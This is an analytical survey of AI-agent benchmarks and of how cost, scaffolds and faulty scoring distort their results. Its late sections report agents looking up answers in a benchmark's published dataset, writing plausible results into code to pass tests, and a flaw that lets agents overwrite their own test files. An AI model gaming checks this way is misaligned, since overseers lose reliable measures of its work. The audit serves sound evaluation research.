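Repeated runs are still needed when a paired test gives a good result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a small p-value (the probability of such a difference arising by chance) from one run of each system describes those two runs but cannot show how much the systems vary. In one of its examples, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks in a single run, and one task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

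### Different step limits and information

The imitation learners' higher step limits gave them an advantage. In the shop, they could take 100 steps against Auto-GPT's 20, but it is hard to know how much this mattered. In the original WebShop experiments, Yao and colleagues found that the imitation learner visited an average of 9.4 pages per episode, so it would often have finished within 20 steps. Some episodes could still have been much longer than average, as with the human experts, who averaged 11.3 pages but had one session of 114.

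GPT-4 made no purchase in 16 of its 50 episodes. If more steps had led it to buy something in all 16, with the same 35.3% precision, it would have had five or six more successes, and its success rate would have been about 35% instead of 24%. This estimate is generous, because the unfinished requests were probably harder than the others and GPT-4 may have meant to give up on some of them. But the possible effect of the step limit is larger than the measured effect of the advice.

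In the household tasks, the unequal step limits make GPT-4's lead more convincing, because it won more games with fewer steps allowed. Yao, Zhao and colleagues note in *ReAct* that some ALFWorld tasks can take an expert policy more than 50 steps. A limit of 35 may therefore have made some games very hard to win for reasons unrelated to judgement.

The shop's adviser also had information that the language models lacked. Yang and colleagues always took the suggestions from the version of the imitation learner that uses product images as well as text, so some of the benefit of a "second opinion" could have come from the images. This effect is probably small, since the learner scored 22.7% with images and 21.3% without, and the shop's scoring rule uses text and prices. The adviser's training on 1,012 human sessions in the same shop was probably a bigger advantage. Giving GPT-4 suggestions from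 the text-only learner would have shown whether the images mattered.

### How strong was the household baseline?

The household imitation learner scored 30.6% in Yang and colleagues' study, below the 35% and 37% that Shridhar and colleagues had reported for unseen rooms. A lower score is not surprising, because the original figures come from the best of eight training runs. GPT-4's 24-game lead over the agent that Yang and colleagues ran is a firm result. Against an agent that matched the best published score of 37%, or about 50 games, the lead would shrink to 15 games, which is borderline at 1.9 standard errors.

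Another doubt arises because the imitation learner's figures in the household table conflict (30.6% of games won, but 44.1% completed with perfect precision). The 44.1% is more likely to be the mistake, because it doesn't match the count of games won and is higher than the best score Shridhar and colleagues published. If it were the real success rate, GPT-4 would be only about six games ahead, a lead that chance could easily explain.

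In the same table, GPT-4 declared 78 games finished, and its precision of 62.8% means it won 49 of them. It won 65 games in total, so it may have won the other 16 without declaring them finished. The figures for GPT-4 with advice fit the same pattern, with 71 games declared finished, 56 of them won, and 13 further wins. On this reading, advice reduced GPT-4's false declarations from 29 to 15. Its precision rose by 2.2 standard errors, which is better evidence of a benefit than the four extra wins. But this is only one of many comparisons these tables allow, and some of those will pass the threshold by luck.

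### An older model with better examples

GPT-4 won 48.5% of the household games. The year before, Yao, Zhao and colleagues had reported 78.4% on the same 134 games for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. The 40-game difference is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. But the two models received very different help, so the difference is not good evidence that GPT-3 was the better household agent.

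ReAct's prompts contained complete example games of the same task type, so a model that had to heat a mug could read how someone had heated another object. The 2023 prompts showed only how to use the tools. Auto-GPT's fixed reply format, or the way the scaffold selected history to include, could also have lowered GPT-4's score, and nobody tested these differences separately.

ReAct's results with PaLM ranged from 48% to 71% across six prompts, which gives some idea of how much the choice of examples matters. If the prompts had been equally good, chance would typically have produced a spread of about 11 points. The actual spread of 23 points is also larger than GPT-4's 18-point lead over the imitation learner. GPT-4's confidence interval, 40% to 57%, does not include uncertainty from the choice of prompt, because it assumes a fixed prompt.

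*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* tested changes to the examples in the prompt and found that they need to suit the task. In one variation, both examples came from a different task type. In another, the prompt contained six examples, one for each type. If a model had learned a general way of reasoning from the examples, these changes should have mattered little. A high score with matching examples therefore partly reflects the prompt writer's knowledge of the test.

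This also counts in Auto-GPT's favour. Yang and colleagues wanted to know how well an agent would do after little adaptation, and giving it complete solutions for each task type would have tested something else. GPT-4's score of 48.5% is a reasonable measure of this for one prompt, but a poor estimate of the best it could do on the household tasks. The same applies to the scores of Claude and GPT-3.5.

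In the shop, ReAct with PaLM fulfilled 40.0% of 500 requests, and Auto-GPT with GPT-4 fulfilled 24% of the first 50. The gap is 2.5 standard errors, but the first 50 requests may be harder than the rest. The fixed rule scored 6.0% on them and 9.6% on all 500, and the imitation learner scored 22.7% and 29.1%. If ReAct's score fell in the same proportion as the imitation learner's, it would be about 31% on the first 50, and its lead over Auto-GPT could be due to chance.

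### Was cost a good reason for a small test?

Yang and colleagues gave the cost of GPT-4 as their main reason for using only 50 requests. One run of the full test set would have cost up to $1,500, so comparing GPT-4 with and without advice would have cost up to $3,000. The researchers ran about 250 GPT-4 episodes in the shop, including repeated runs. Even if they had used all of these to compare five suggestions with none, they could have covered only 125 requests. An eight-point gain would then have been only 1.4 standard errors, so the budget was too small to answer the question.

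Results on a small test can sometimes predict results on a large one. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used 100 selected examples to estimate models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with more than 10,000 questions. The average error was less than 2%. The method selects questions that predict performance on the others, so it requires results from earlier models. It can also fail for a model with unusual strengths. Few prompted agents had attempted WebShop by June 2023, and the first 50 requests were not selected this way.

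The imitation learners are small models that anyone can run without paying for each reply, so cost does not explain why they were tested on only 50 requests. Their scores on all 500 would have shown whether the first 50 were unusually hard. Listing the outcomes for each request would also have cost nothing and made the paired comparison possible.

### Claims that survive

The best-supported claim is that GPT-4 was the strongest of the four language models in the household, under the prompts and settings the researchers used. It won 65 games, and the next best model won 11. GPT-4 was probably also the best of the four in the shop, but 12 purchases against 7 are not enough to establish that. Auto-GPT with GPT-4 also beat the household imitation learner that the researchers ran. The broader claim that it surpasses models designed for these tasks does not hold in the household, where GPT-2 had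 earlier scored 95%. The evidence from the shop is too weak to show whether the claim holds there.

The shopping results give some support to the claim that advice "significantly enhances" performance, since all three working models improved. Together they fulfilled 25 of 150 requests without advice and an average of 38.5 with five suggestions, a gain of about 1.9 standard errors. The models were given the same 50 requests and the same adviser, so their gains are not independent evidence. In the household tasks, the three models won 86 games without advice and 85 with it. GPT-4 won four more games with advice, a difference well within chance.

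The evidence that advice harmed GPT-3.5 in the household is stronger. With advice, GPT-3.5 declared 63 games finished instead of 116, and in the printed turns it followed repetitive suggestions, so bad advice clearly changed what it did. Its wins also fell from ten to four, but that drop is only 1.7 standard errors. A larger test would be necessary to measure how many games it lost because of the advice.

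## Late 2023: common test suites for agents

Yang and colleagues tested Auto-GPT in only two environments, and in one of them they could afford only 50 tasks. Between July and November 2023, three other groups published larger tests that anyone could run. AgentBench tests language models in eight environments with the same simple scaffold. WebArena provides working copies of websites and checks what the agent did on them. GAIA consists of questions that usually require tools such as a web browser, and its researchers tested Auto-GPT on it. All three allow much better comparisons than the anecdotes of that spring, but they measure different things, and none became the standard. By 2026 the leading agents' scores on WebArena and GAIA were so close that neither test could reliably rank them.

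### AgentBench: one scaffold for 27 models

Liu and colleagues released AgentBench in August 2023. They adapted ALFWorld, WebShop and a set of web-browsing tasks from earlier benchmarks and added five other environments. In one of AgentBench's command-line tasks, the agent has to read a log of stock trades and report how many times Bob sold a stock.

AgentBench tested 27 models, from GPT-4 down to open models with six billion parameters, all with the same scaffold. At each turn the model wrote a thought and an action in a single reply, following a simple demonstration in the instructions. It had one attempt per task, at temperature zero. When the history grew beyond about 3,500 tokens, the program dropped the oldest turns and added a note with the number of missing messages.

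| Environment | What the agent does | Average of 27 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | answers questions about a computer or changes its files | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.9 |
| Database | reads or changes tables with SQL commands | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge graph | answers questions from a very large store of facts | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.2 |
| Card game | leads a team of fish against a simple program | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.2 |
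| Puzzles | works out a story by asking yes-or-no questions | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.7 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | finds, treats and moves objects | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.0 |
| Shopping (WebShop) | buys a product that fits a request | 30.7 | 61.1 | 2.0 |
| Browsing | chooses the next step on recorded web pages | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.5 |

In AgentBench, GPT-4 won 39 of the 50 household games (78%), compared with 48.5% of 134 games with Auto-GPT. The gap was even larger for Claude, which won 58% in AgentBench and 8.2% with Auto-GPT. Chance is very unlikely to explain either gap, although the games differed and the model versions may have too. Claude's low scores in the 2023 Auto-GPT study are therefore weak evidence of what it could do in household games with a different prompt. Vicuna scored zero in the shop with Auto-GPT because it could not follow the reply format, but its task scores in AgentBench were between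 2.2 and 41.7, depending on the version.

The shopping figures are task scores, which give partial credit, and they differ little among the commercial models. GPT-3.5 scored highest at 64.1, and GPT-4 scored 61.1. On the household tasks, the same two models were 62 points apart.

### A weighted score

A plain average over the eight environments would depend too much on shopping, where partial credit makes points easy to get. Liu and colleagues therefore divided each score by the average that the 27 models achieved in that environment, and then took the mean:

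overall score = (1/8) × Σ (model's score in environment i ÷ average score in environment i)

This gives GPT-4 78.0 / 13.0 = 6.0 on the household task and 61.1 / 30.7 = 2.0 on the shopping task. The mean of its eight ratios is 4.01, so GPT-4 did about four times as well as the average model. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.32, and the best open model, codellama-34b, averaged 0.96.

Liu and colleagues fixed these averages as permanent weights so that later scores would be comparable. The overall score therefore still depends on which models were in the first group. Those models averaged only 3.5 on the puzzles, so puzzle points now count heavily. Ten more points on the puzzles would raise GPT-4's overall score by 0.36, while ten more on the shopping task would raise it by 0.04. A perfect agent would score about 10.1, with more than a third of that coming from the puzzles. For choosing an online shopping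 model, the shopping score is a better guide than the total.

### How the episodes ended

AgentBench also records why each episode stopped. The table gives percentages for four of the environments, averaged over the models.

| Ending | Household | Shopping | Database | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended normally | 13.1 | 54.9 | 37.9 | 14.0 |
| Invalid format | 0.0 | 17.2 | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| Invalid action | 64.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
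| Step limit reached, or constant repetition | 22.1 | 27.8 | 8.0 | 82.5 |
| History too long for the model | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 |

A normal ending is not necessarily a success. On the command line, 75% of episodes ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%.

Across all eight environments, the most common failure was running out of steps or repeating the same output, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign of weak reasoning and decision making. In the household environment, however, most episodes ended because the model wrote a command that was not allowed. A scaffold can repair some of these mistakes. With Wu and colleagues' program, which replaced each reply with the most similar valid command, GPT-3.5 scored 54% in ALFWorld, compared with 16% in AgentBench. The database environment did not let the model retry after a formatting error.

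These percentages mostly describe weak models, because 19 of the 27 models were open models that failed nearly all the household tasks. They are a poor guide to how GPT-4 failed.

AgentBench made it possible to compare models under equal conditions, with hundreds of tasks and a withheld test set. By design, it could not show whether a more elaborate agent such as Auto-GPT performs better than a simple loop using the same model.

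### WebArena: checking what happened on the website

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more realistic setting for web tasks, with a shop, a discussion forum, a GitLab-based site for software projects, and the administration pages of an online store. These sites run on open-source software that many real sites use, and they contain data from real sites. The environment also includes a map, a copy of Wikipedia and other aids. Testers run everything on their own computers, and a script resets the sites to the same starting state before a new test.

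The agent receives the page as a list of numbered elements and responds with actions such as clicking element 1582. In one of the harder tasks, it has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map, plan a short route between them and write that route into a file in a software project.

The benchmark has 812 tasks, and the scoring depends on what the user asked for. If the user wanted information, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. It may require an exact match or certain key words, or it may use GPT-4 to judge whether the two answers mean the same thing. If the user wanted something done, the program inspects the website. For example, if the user wanted the agent to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program opens the newest post and checks that it is in the New York section and contains the words "a car in NYC". Any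 sequence of clicks that produces this post counts as a success.

Unlike WebShop, WebArena includes some impossible tasks, such as finding the telephone number of a shop that does not list one. The correct response is to report that the task cannot be done.

### One instruction and two success rates

Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 two worked examples and had it reason in writing before each action. At first they also instructed it to stop if it judged a task impossible. GPT-4 succeeded on 11.70% of the tasks and wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible ones impossible, so they removed the instruction. The success rate then rose to 14.41%, the figure people usually quote.

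The published percentages fit 776 feasible and 36 impossible tasks, which makes it possible to work out the counts.

| Model | Instruction to stop | Feasible tasks completed (of 776) | Impossible tasks recognised (of 36) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 50 | 21 | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 47 | 3 | 6.16% |
| GPT-4 | yes | 67 | 28 | 11.70% |
| GPT-4 | no | 101 | 16 | 14.41% |

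Without the instruction, GPT-4 completed 34 more feasible tasks but recognised 12 fewer impossible ones. GPT-3.5 got worse overall because it almost stopped recognising impossible tasks and completed no more feasible ones. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 was about three points with the instruction and eight without it. An agent that declared every task impossible without looking at any pages would score 4.4%, slightly below the 5.05% scored by the Google model in the study.

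Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, averaging just under two minutes per task. About half of their failures came from misreading the request, leaving out part of the answer or not finishing the task. Their score therefore reflects quick work by capable people and, as in WebShop, is not an upper limit.

Zhou and colleagues produced the 812 tasks by writing 241 templates and filling in each one about three different ways, so the tasks are less varied than 812 separately written ones would be. Tasks from the same template can still differ in difficulty. For example, copying one software project takes much less work than copying all of a company's projects. GPT-4 completed every version of a task for only four templates.

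### GAIA: short answers from the open web

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) used simpler scoring in *GAIA*. They wrote 466 questions, each with one short, factual answer, and a program checks only that answer. An easy question asks how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial on acne, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. The answer is 90. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks which member of one astronaut's training group spent the least time in space, and how many minutes that was.

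The questions have three levels of difficulty. Level 1 usually takes no more than five steps and at most one tool. Level 2 takes roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 has no upper limit on either. Two more people independently answered each question to check that it had only one correct answer. Only 68% of the first drafts were usable without changes. People got 92% of the final questions right.

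The scoring needs no human judge, but it is sensitive to how an answer is written. The instructions tell the agent not to add units, articles or abbreviations unless the question asks for them. *AutoAgent* (2025) criticises this matching for ignoring equivalent answers, such as "840 citations". A correct answer earns full credit however the agent reached it, including by guessing or from memory.

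GAIA doesn't require agents to change anything on a website. Mialon and colleagues left out posting comments, uploading files and booking meetings because they did not want agents to spam real sites. An agent still has to decide what to search for and which page to open next. A bad decision usually only wastes time, whereas buying the wrong product in WebShop ends the episode.

### Auto-GPT's result on GAIA

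Mialon and colleagues ran Auto-GPT with GPT-4 and recorded the exact version of its code. One of them, Craig Swift, worked at AutoGPT, so they are less likely to have set it up badly.

| Method | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo without tools | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
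| GPT-4 with plugins chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First page of a web search | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |

The GAIA paper describes Auto-GPT as disappointing compared with GPT-4 without plugins, even on Level 1. But in the paper's table, Auto-GPT scored 14.4% on Level 1 and GPT-4 without plugins scored 9.1%. Auto-GPT did score lower than GPT-4 without plugins on Level 2, and lower than GPT-4 with plugins on Level 1.

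Later tables give slightly different numbers. *Eliza* (2025) lists 15.05% for Auto-GPT on Level 1 and 0.63% on Level 2. These figures probably cover only the questions whose answers Mialon and colleagues withheld. Level 1 has 146 questions, and *Agent KB* (2025) reports that 53 of them are in the public set. Auto-GPT would score 15.05% by answering 14 of the other 93 correctly, while the original 14.4% matches 21 correct answers out of all 146. Both sets of figures put Auto-GPT ahead of plain GPT-4 on Level 1 and behind it on Level 2.

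Neither version shows that Auto-GPT's loop helped. Auto-GPT answered about 22 of the 466 questions correctly, and GPT-4 without any tools averaged about 20. Auto-GPT's lead on Level 1 is only about 1.4 standard errors, and on Level 2 it got one question right, while GPT-4 averaged six. It also took 7.6 minutes per Level 1 question, about 40 times as long as GPT-4 and slightly longer than a person.

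Tools were useful, since GPT-4 with plugins answered about 68 questions. But a person had picked the plugins for each question, so Mialon and colleagues regarded that score as an estimate of GPT-4's potential. Auto-GPT had to choose its own tools. The researchers suspected that its prompts and settings for GPT-4 partly caused its poor results, and they called for a new evaluation.

### What each test holds fixed

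AgentBench fixes the scaffold, so a difference between two scores comes mainly from the models. WebArena fixes the websites, tasks and checks, but anyone can enter any combination of model and scaffold. GAIA fixes even less, because agents may use any tools and are scored only on their final answer. A high score on WebArena or GAIA therefore reflects the model and scaffold together. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, makes the same point about two WebArena results above 70%, both from agents with specialised search and memory.

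The benchmarks also trade off realism against repeatability. GAIA uses the real web, where a page may change or disappear. Mialon and colleagues chose stable sources and specified dates where necessary, but they still expected the benchmark to decay. WebArena's sites stay the same, but a private copy still depends on its parts remaining available. In a test from October 2026, *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because the Wikipedia data could no longer be downloaded. AgentBench is easy to repeat but contains the most artificial tasks.

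GAIA withholds the answers to some of its questions, which gives it some protection against agents tuned to the test, but only if people report results on those questions. *Agent KB* reports results for the 165 public questions because most earlier work had done so. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) reports one agent's scores on both sets: 75.2% on the public questions and 67.1% on the withheld ones. The two sets have almost the same mix of difficulty levels. Familiarity with the public questions could explain the gap, but the gap is 1.9 standard errors, so it could also be due to chance.

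### Scores in 2026

| Test | High-scoring agent in 2026 | Score | GPT-4 in 2023 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, original | WebTactix with DeepSeek v3.2 (mid-2026) | 74.3% | 14.4% | 78.2% |
| WebArena, corrected | NorthCUA-Pro (November) | 73.9% | – | – |
| GAIA, withheld questions | OPS-Agentic-Search, several models (April) | 92.4% | 14.6% with plugins, all questions | 92%, all questions |

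Progress on WebArena was fast at first. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a rise from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. A specialised business agent achieved the later score. The 74.3% in the table is from Steel.dev, a website that collects results from many benchmarks.

Many researchers now use WebArena-Verified, which corrects errors in the original and has the same number of tasks. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 at 71.6%, Claude Fable 5 at 71.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 70.3%. NorthCUA-Pro, a model trained to operate computers, scores 73.9%. With 812 tasks, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the order of these five could easily be due to chance. The scores also come from several sources that used different settings. The test therefore no longer separates the best agents from one another, though it can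 still distinguish them from clearly weaker ones.

Tasks that involve more than one site are especially hard. NorthCUA-Pro completed only 17 of 48 such tasks (35%), compared with 76.3% of single-site tasks. On *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a harder successor, the coding agents Codex (running GPT-6.1 Sol) and Claude Code (running Opus 5.5) tied for first place at 62.3% with 50 steps per task. The best result with a simpler general-purpose scaffold was 30.3%, although that scaffold ran different models.

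GAIA is closer to its ceiling. Steel.dev's copy of the official leaderboard, last updated on 16 April 2026, lists two agents at 92.36% and the next two at 91.69% and 91.36%. On the 301 withheld questions, these scores correspond to 278, 276 and 275 correct answers. A gap of three questions is far too small to rank the agents, and all four are level with the human score. OPS-Agentic-Search, one of the two leaders, combines models from six developers, so its score doesn't show how well any single model performs. Runs that use one model can score much lower and still be expensive. The best one in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Claude Opus 4 at high reasoning effort, scored 64.8% on the public questions and cost $666.

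The public questions are still used, for example in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), which also tests agents on a successor called GAIA2. In GAIA2 the agent works with simulated email, calendar, messaging and shopping programs, and new messages arrive while it is working. GAIA2 includes actions with consequences, which the original left out, but it replaces the real web with a simulation.

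Current scores for AgentBench are harder to give. Steel.dev's *AgentBench leaderboard* mainly covers a later version in which models act through structured function calls, so its entries cannot be compared directly with GPT-4's 4.01. Steel.dev also warns that users submit the results themselves and that entries from different versions of the test harness may not be comparable. Researchers also split the suite into its parts. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes AgentBench's household, shopping, command-line and knowledge-graph tasks as separate tests, each with its own measure. *Depth Before Breadth* uses only the original ALFWorld and WebShop. AgentBench's household test could hardly rank today's best agents, since it has only 50 games and GPT-4 had already won 39 of them in 2023.

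## 2024 to 2026: audits of cost, scaffolds and scoring

From 2024 to 2026, several groups of researchers measured how factors other than better decisions affect an agent's score on tests like WebArena. Developers can raise the score by paying for more attempts or writing rules for the test's own tasks, and a faulty scoring program can raise or lower it. Some elaborate agents did no better than a plain model that tried again. On a customer-service test, an agent could pass 38% of the tasks by doing nothing, while web tests rejected many results that human reviewers accepted.

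### Paying for accuracy

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argued that testers should report an agent's cost along with its accuracy. A language model's answers vary, so trying again can turn a failure into a success, provided that something shows when an attempt has worked. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

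1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem half the time would solve it 97% of the time within five attempts. The extra attempts cost more money, but the model is no better at solving the problem on any single attempt.

The researchers tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with example tests that an agent can run on its own code. They ran three elaborate agents, LDB, Reflexion and LATS, which variously debug their programs, reflect on their mistakes and explore alternative solutions. For comparison, they built three simple baselines:

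- Retry runs the model again, up to five times, if its program fails the example tests.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5, so that later attempts vary more.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones after failures.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents, with no significant difference between them. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had compared a new agent with any of these baselines on HumanEval. It was therefore unclear whether reflection and debugging had caused the reported gains or whether extra attempts alone would have produced similar ones.

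They left open whether such methods help on harder programming tasks. The baselines also need a safe way to check an attempt, such as running a program's tests before trying again. Online decision making often lacks one. In WebShop, for example, the episode ends with the first purchase.

To compare agents on both measures, Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and look for the *Pareto frontier*, the agents that no alternative beats on both. Mixtures of agents count as alternatives. If a customer sends a share q of tasks to agent A and the rest to agent B, the average accuracy and cost are

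accuracy = q·a_A + (1 − q)·a_B and cost = q·c_A + (1 − q)·c_B.

A third agent is therefore a good buy only if it lies above the line between A and B on the plot.

A researcher testing whether a new training method works may prefer to ignore dollar costs, because prices change for unrelated reasons. A company choosing an agent needs to know those costs, and a benchmark built for researchers can mislead it. For example, NovelQA asks all its questions about a novel at once, after the model has read the book. On that test, a system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the whole novel. Real users ask one question at a time, and Kapoor and colleagues found that the look-up system then costs over 20 times less, with about the same accuracy. They recommend publishing the number of tokens as well as the price, so that readers can recalculate the cost later.

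### Rules written for the test

In mid-2024 the top agent on WebArena's leaderboard was STeP, with a success rate of 35.8%, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written policies for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, several tasks on the benchmark's forum site involve visiting a user's profile, and STeP's policy was to add "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This policy would fail if the site changed the format of its addresses. Even if each such step worked 98% of the time, independently of the others, a task that needed 24 of them would succeed only about 62% of the time.

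Kapoor and colleagues did not accuse STeP's developers of cheating, since STeP was meant to combine policies for tasks known in advance. But a company looking for an agent to use on other websites could easily misread the score. WebArena had no held-out tasks that would have shown how STeP performed on tasks it wasn't designed for.

The data a benchmark should hold out depends on how general an ability it is meant to measure. New requests from the same pool, as in WebShop, are enough to test shopping in one shop, but a test of general web use needs whole tasks that developers have never seen. Kapoor and colleagues sorted 17 agent benchmarks by this standard.

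| Ability the benchmark is meant to measure | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that do |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | new examples | 1 of 1 |
| One task, such as booking flights, even if conditions change | examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as the web | whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Tasks in any domain | whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks met the standard, even counting those whose designers had only planned a suitable held-out set. The researchers often had to guess how general a benchmark was meant to be, so some benchmarks may belong in a different row. For single-task benchmarks, they suggest also testing the leading agents in the real setting, as Yao and colleagues did when they ran their WebShop agents on Amazon.

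### Same model, different scaffold

Kapoor and Stroebl later led the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project to test agents under common conditions. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, which cover web use, programming, scientific research and customer service. Earlier results were hard to compare because only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of these models with the same scaffold. A shared test harness spread the 21,730 runs over hundreds of virtual machines and recorded the cost of each run. The total was about $40,000.

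One of the benchmarks was Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites. The team ran it with two scaffolds: SeeAct, which works from screenshots, and Browser-Use, a general framework for automating a browser. The team tested Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 with both, so comparing its results shows the effect of changing only the scaffold.

| Scaffold | Tasks completed | Cost of the run | Cost per completed task |
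|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-Use | 120 (40.0%) | $1,577 | $13.14 |
| SeeAct | 110 (36.7%) | $246 | $2.24 |

Browser-Use cost more than six times as much as SeeAct and completed ten more tasks. If the results are independent, that lead is less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance, but the difference in cost is far too large to be. Claude models generally did better with Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a test that used only one scaffold would have favoured one company's models.

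The team also built a general scaffold and compared it with scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, but the general one was usually cheaper. A developer who reports only the specialised result shows what the model can do after someone has studied that kind of task. ReAct's carefully chosen examples present the same difficulty.

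Spending more on the model often brought little benefit. The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap Google model, was on it for seven. An agent can be on the frontier despite low accuracy, because the leaderboard includes the option of using no agent, at zero cost and zero accuracy. The agent with the most successes per dollar is therefore always on the frontier, however often it fails. Rankings by cost can also change suddenly when prices change. The price of OpenAI's model o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

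### More reasoning, mixed results

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared a high-effort reasoning setting with a lower one or with none for four models. Higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The abstract reports higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 comparisons include ties.

More reasoning did not reliably increase success with these models and scaffolds, but the comparisons do not show that it is harmful. If effort made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, 21 or more of the 36 would come out this way about one time in five. High effort also meant a fairly small budget for Anthropic's models, 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

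The scaffold may determine whether more reasoning effort raises an agent's score. In GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs, maximum effort greatly raised the score with the standard scaffold but made almost no difference with the one that preserved the model's reasoning.

Ndzomga (2026) points out in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* that most of the leaderboard's results come from a single run of each configuration. Running one agent through the leaderboard's benchmarks once typically costs about $800, so repeating everything is expensive. Ndzomga proposes using only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents passed, because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails cannot distinguish between them. In a standard statistical model of tests, the information a task gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing, which is largest when p is one half.

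The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. When Ndzomga used it to compare agents whose scaffold was not used to choose the tasks, the small set still ordered about 90% of pairs the same way as the full benchmark. Predictions of the actual scores were much less accurate. The method therefore suits ranking agents, though it is most likely to misorder those with nearly equal scores. It also needs updating as agents improve, because tasks of medium difficulty become easy.

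### What the run records contained

The leaderboard team also used language models to search the records of 1,634 runs on three of the benchmarks and checked a sample of the findings by hand. In eight cases, an agent working on AssistantBench, whose questions require searching the open web, found the answers in the benchmark's published dataset or in a research paper. On the programming tasks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

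Success rates also count different kinds of failure equally. A web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit-card details while trying. In the customer-service test, agents booked flights with the wrong card, and the success rate counted this like any other failure. WebShop's success rate likewise counts an unsuitable purchase the same as no purchase.

Some of the faults lay outside the agents. Roughly 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. In AssistantBench, the test instructions were to return a blank if no answer could be found, while the scaffold's instructions were to return something and set a marker to "false". Some models then returned an explanation for abstaining, which the scoring program treated as an answer.

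The worst fault was in a scaffold from the official code for tau-bench, the customer-service test. Some of the worked examples in its prompt were tasks from the test itself. The team discovered this after paying for the runs, which it then excluded.

### Passing a test by doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide such problems into two kinds. A benchmark has *task validity* if an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has *outcome validity* if the scoring program reports success if and only if the agent did the task. A score measures the ability only when both hold:

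the agent has the ability ⇔ it completes the task ⇔ the program reports success.

In tau-bench, an agent handles a customer's request by looking up and changing records in a database. Of the 50 airline tasks, 19 (38%) are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that cannot be changed. A good agent would check the rules, refuse and leave the booking alone, so the scoring program counts an unchanged database as a success for these tasks.

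Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It looked up no bookings and applied no airline rules, but it passed all the impossible tasks because it left the database unchanged. It succeeded on 38% of all tasks, compared with 35% for an agent running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. Another 2% of the tasks required the reply to contain specific text from the database. An agent that printed the entire database would pass those as well, for a total of 40%.

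The GPT-4o agent may have earned many of its successes on feasible tasks, where the empty agent scored zero, so it was not necessarily the less useful of the two. The overall success rate doesn't show this difference. Reporting results separately for feasible and impossible tasks would show it, as would requiring agents to refuse impossible tasks explicitly and give the right reason. WebArena has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because far fewer of its tasks are impossible.

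Zhu and colleagues drew on their experience to write a checklist, then applied it to ten popular benchmarks, including GAIA, WebArena and SWE-bench. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in the reporting of their results or limitations. The flaws varied greatly in size.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | the agent can overwrite the files that test its work | up to 100% with no task solved |
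| tau-bench, airline (customer service) | doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | the tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | the program ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
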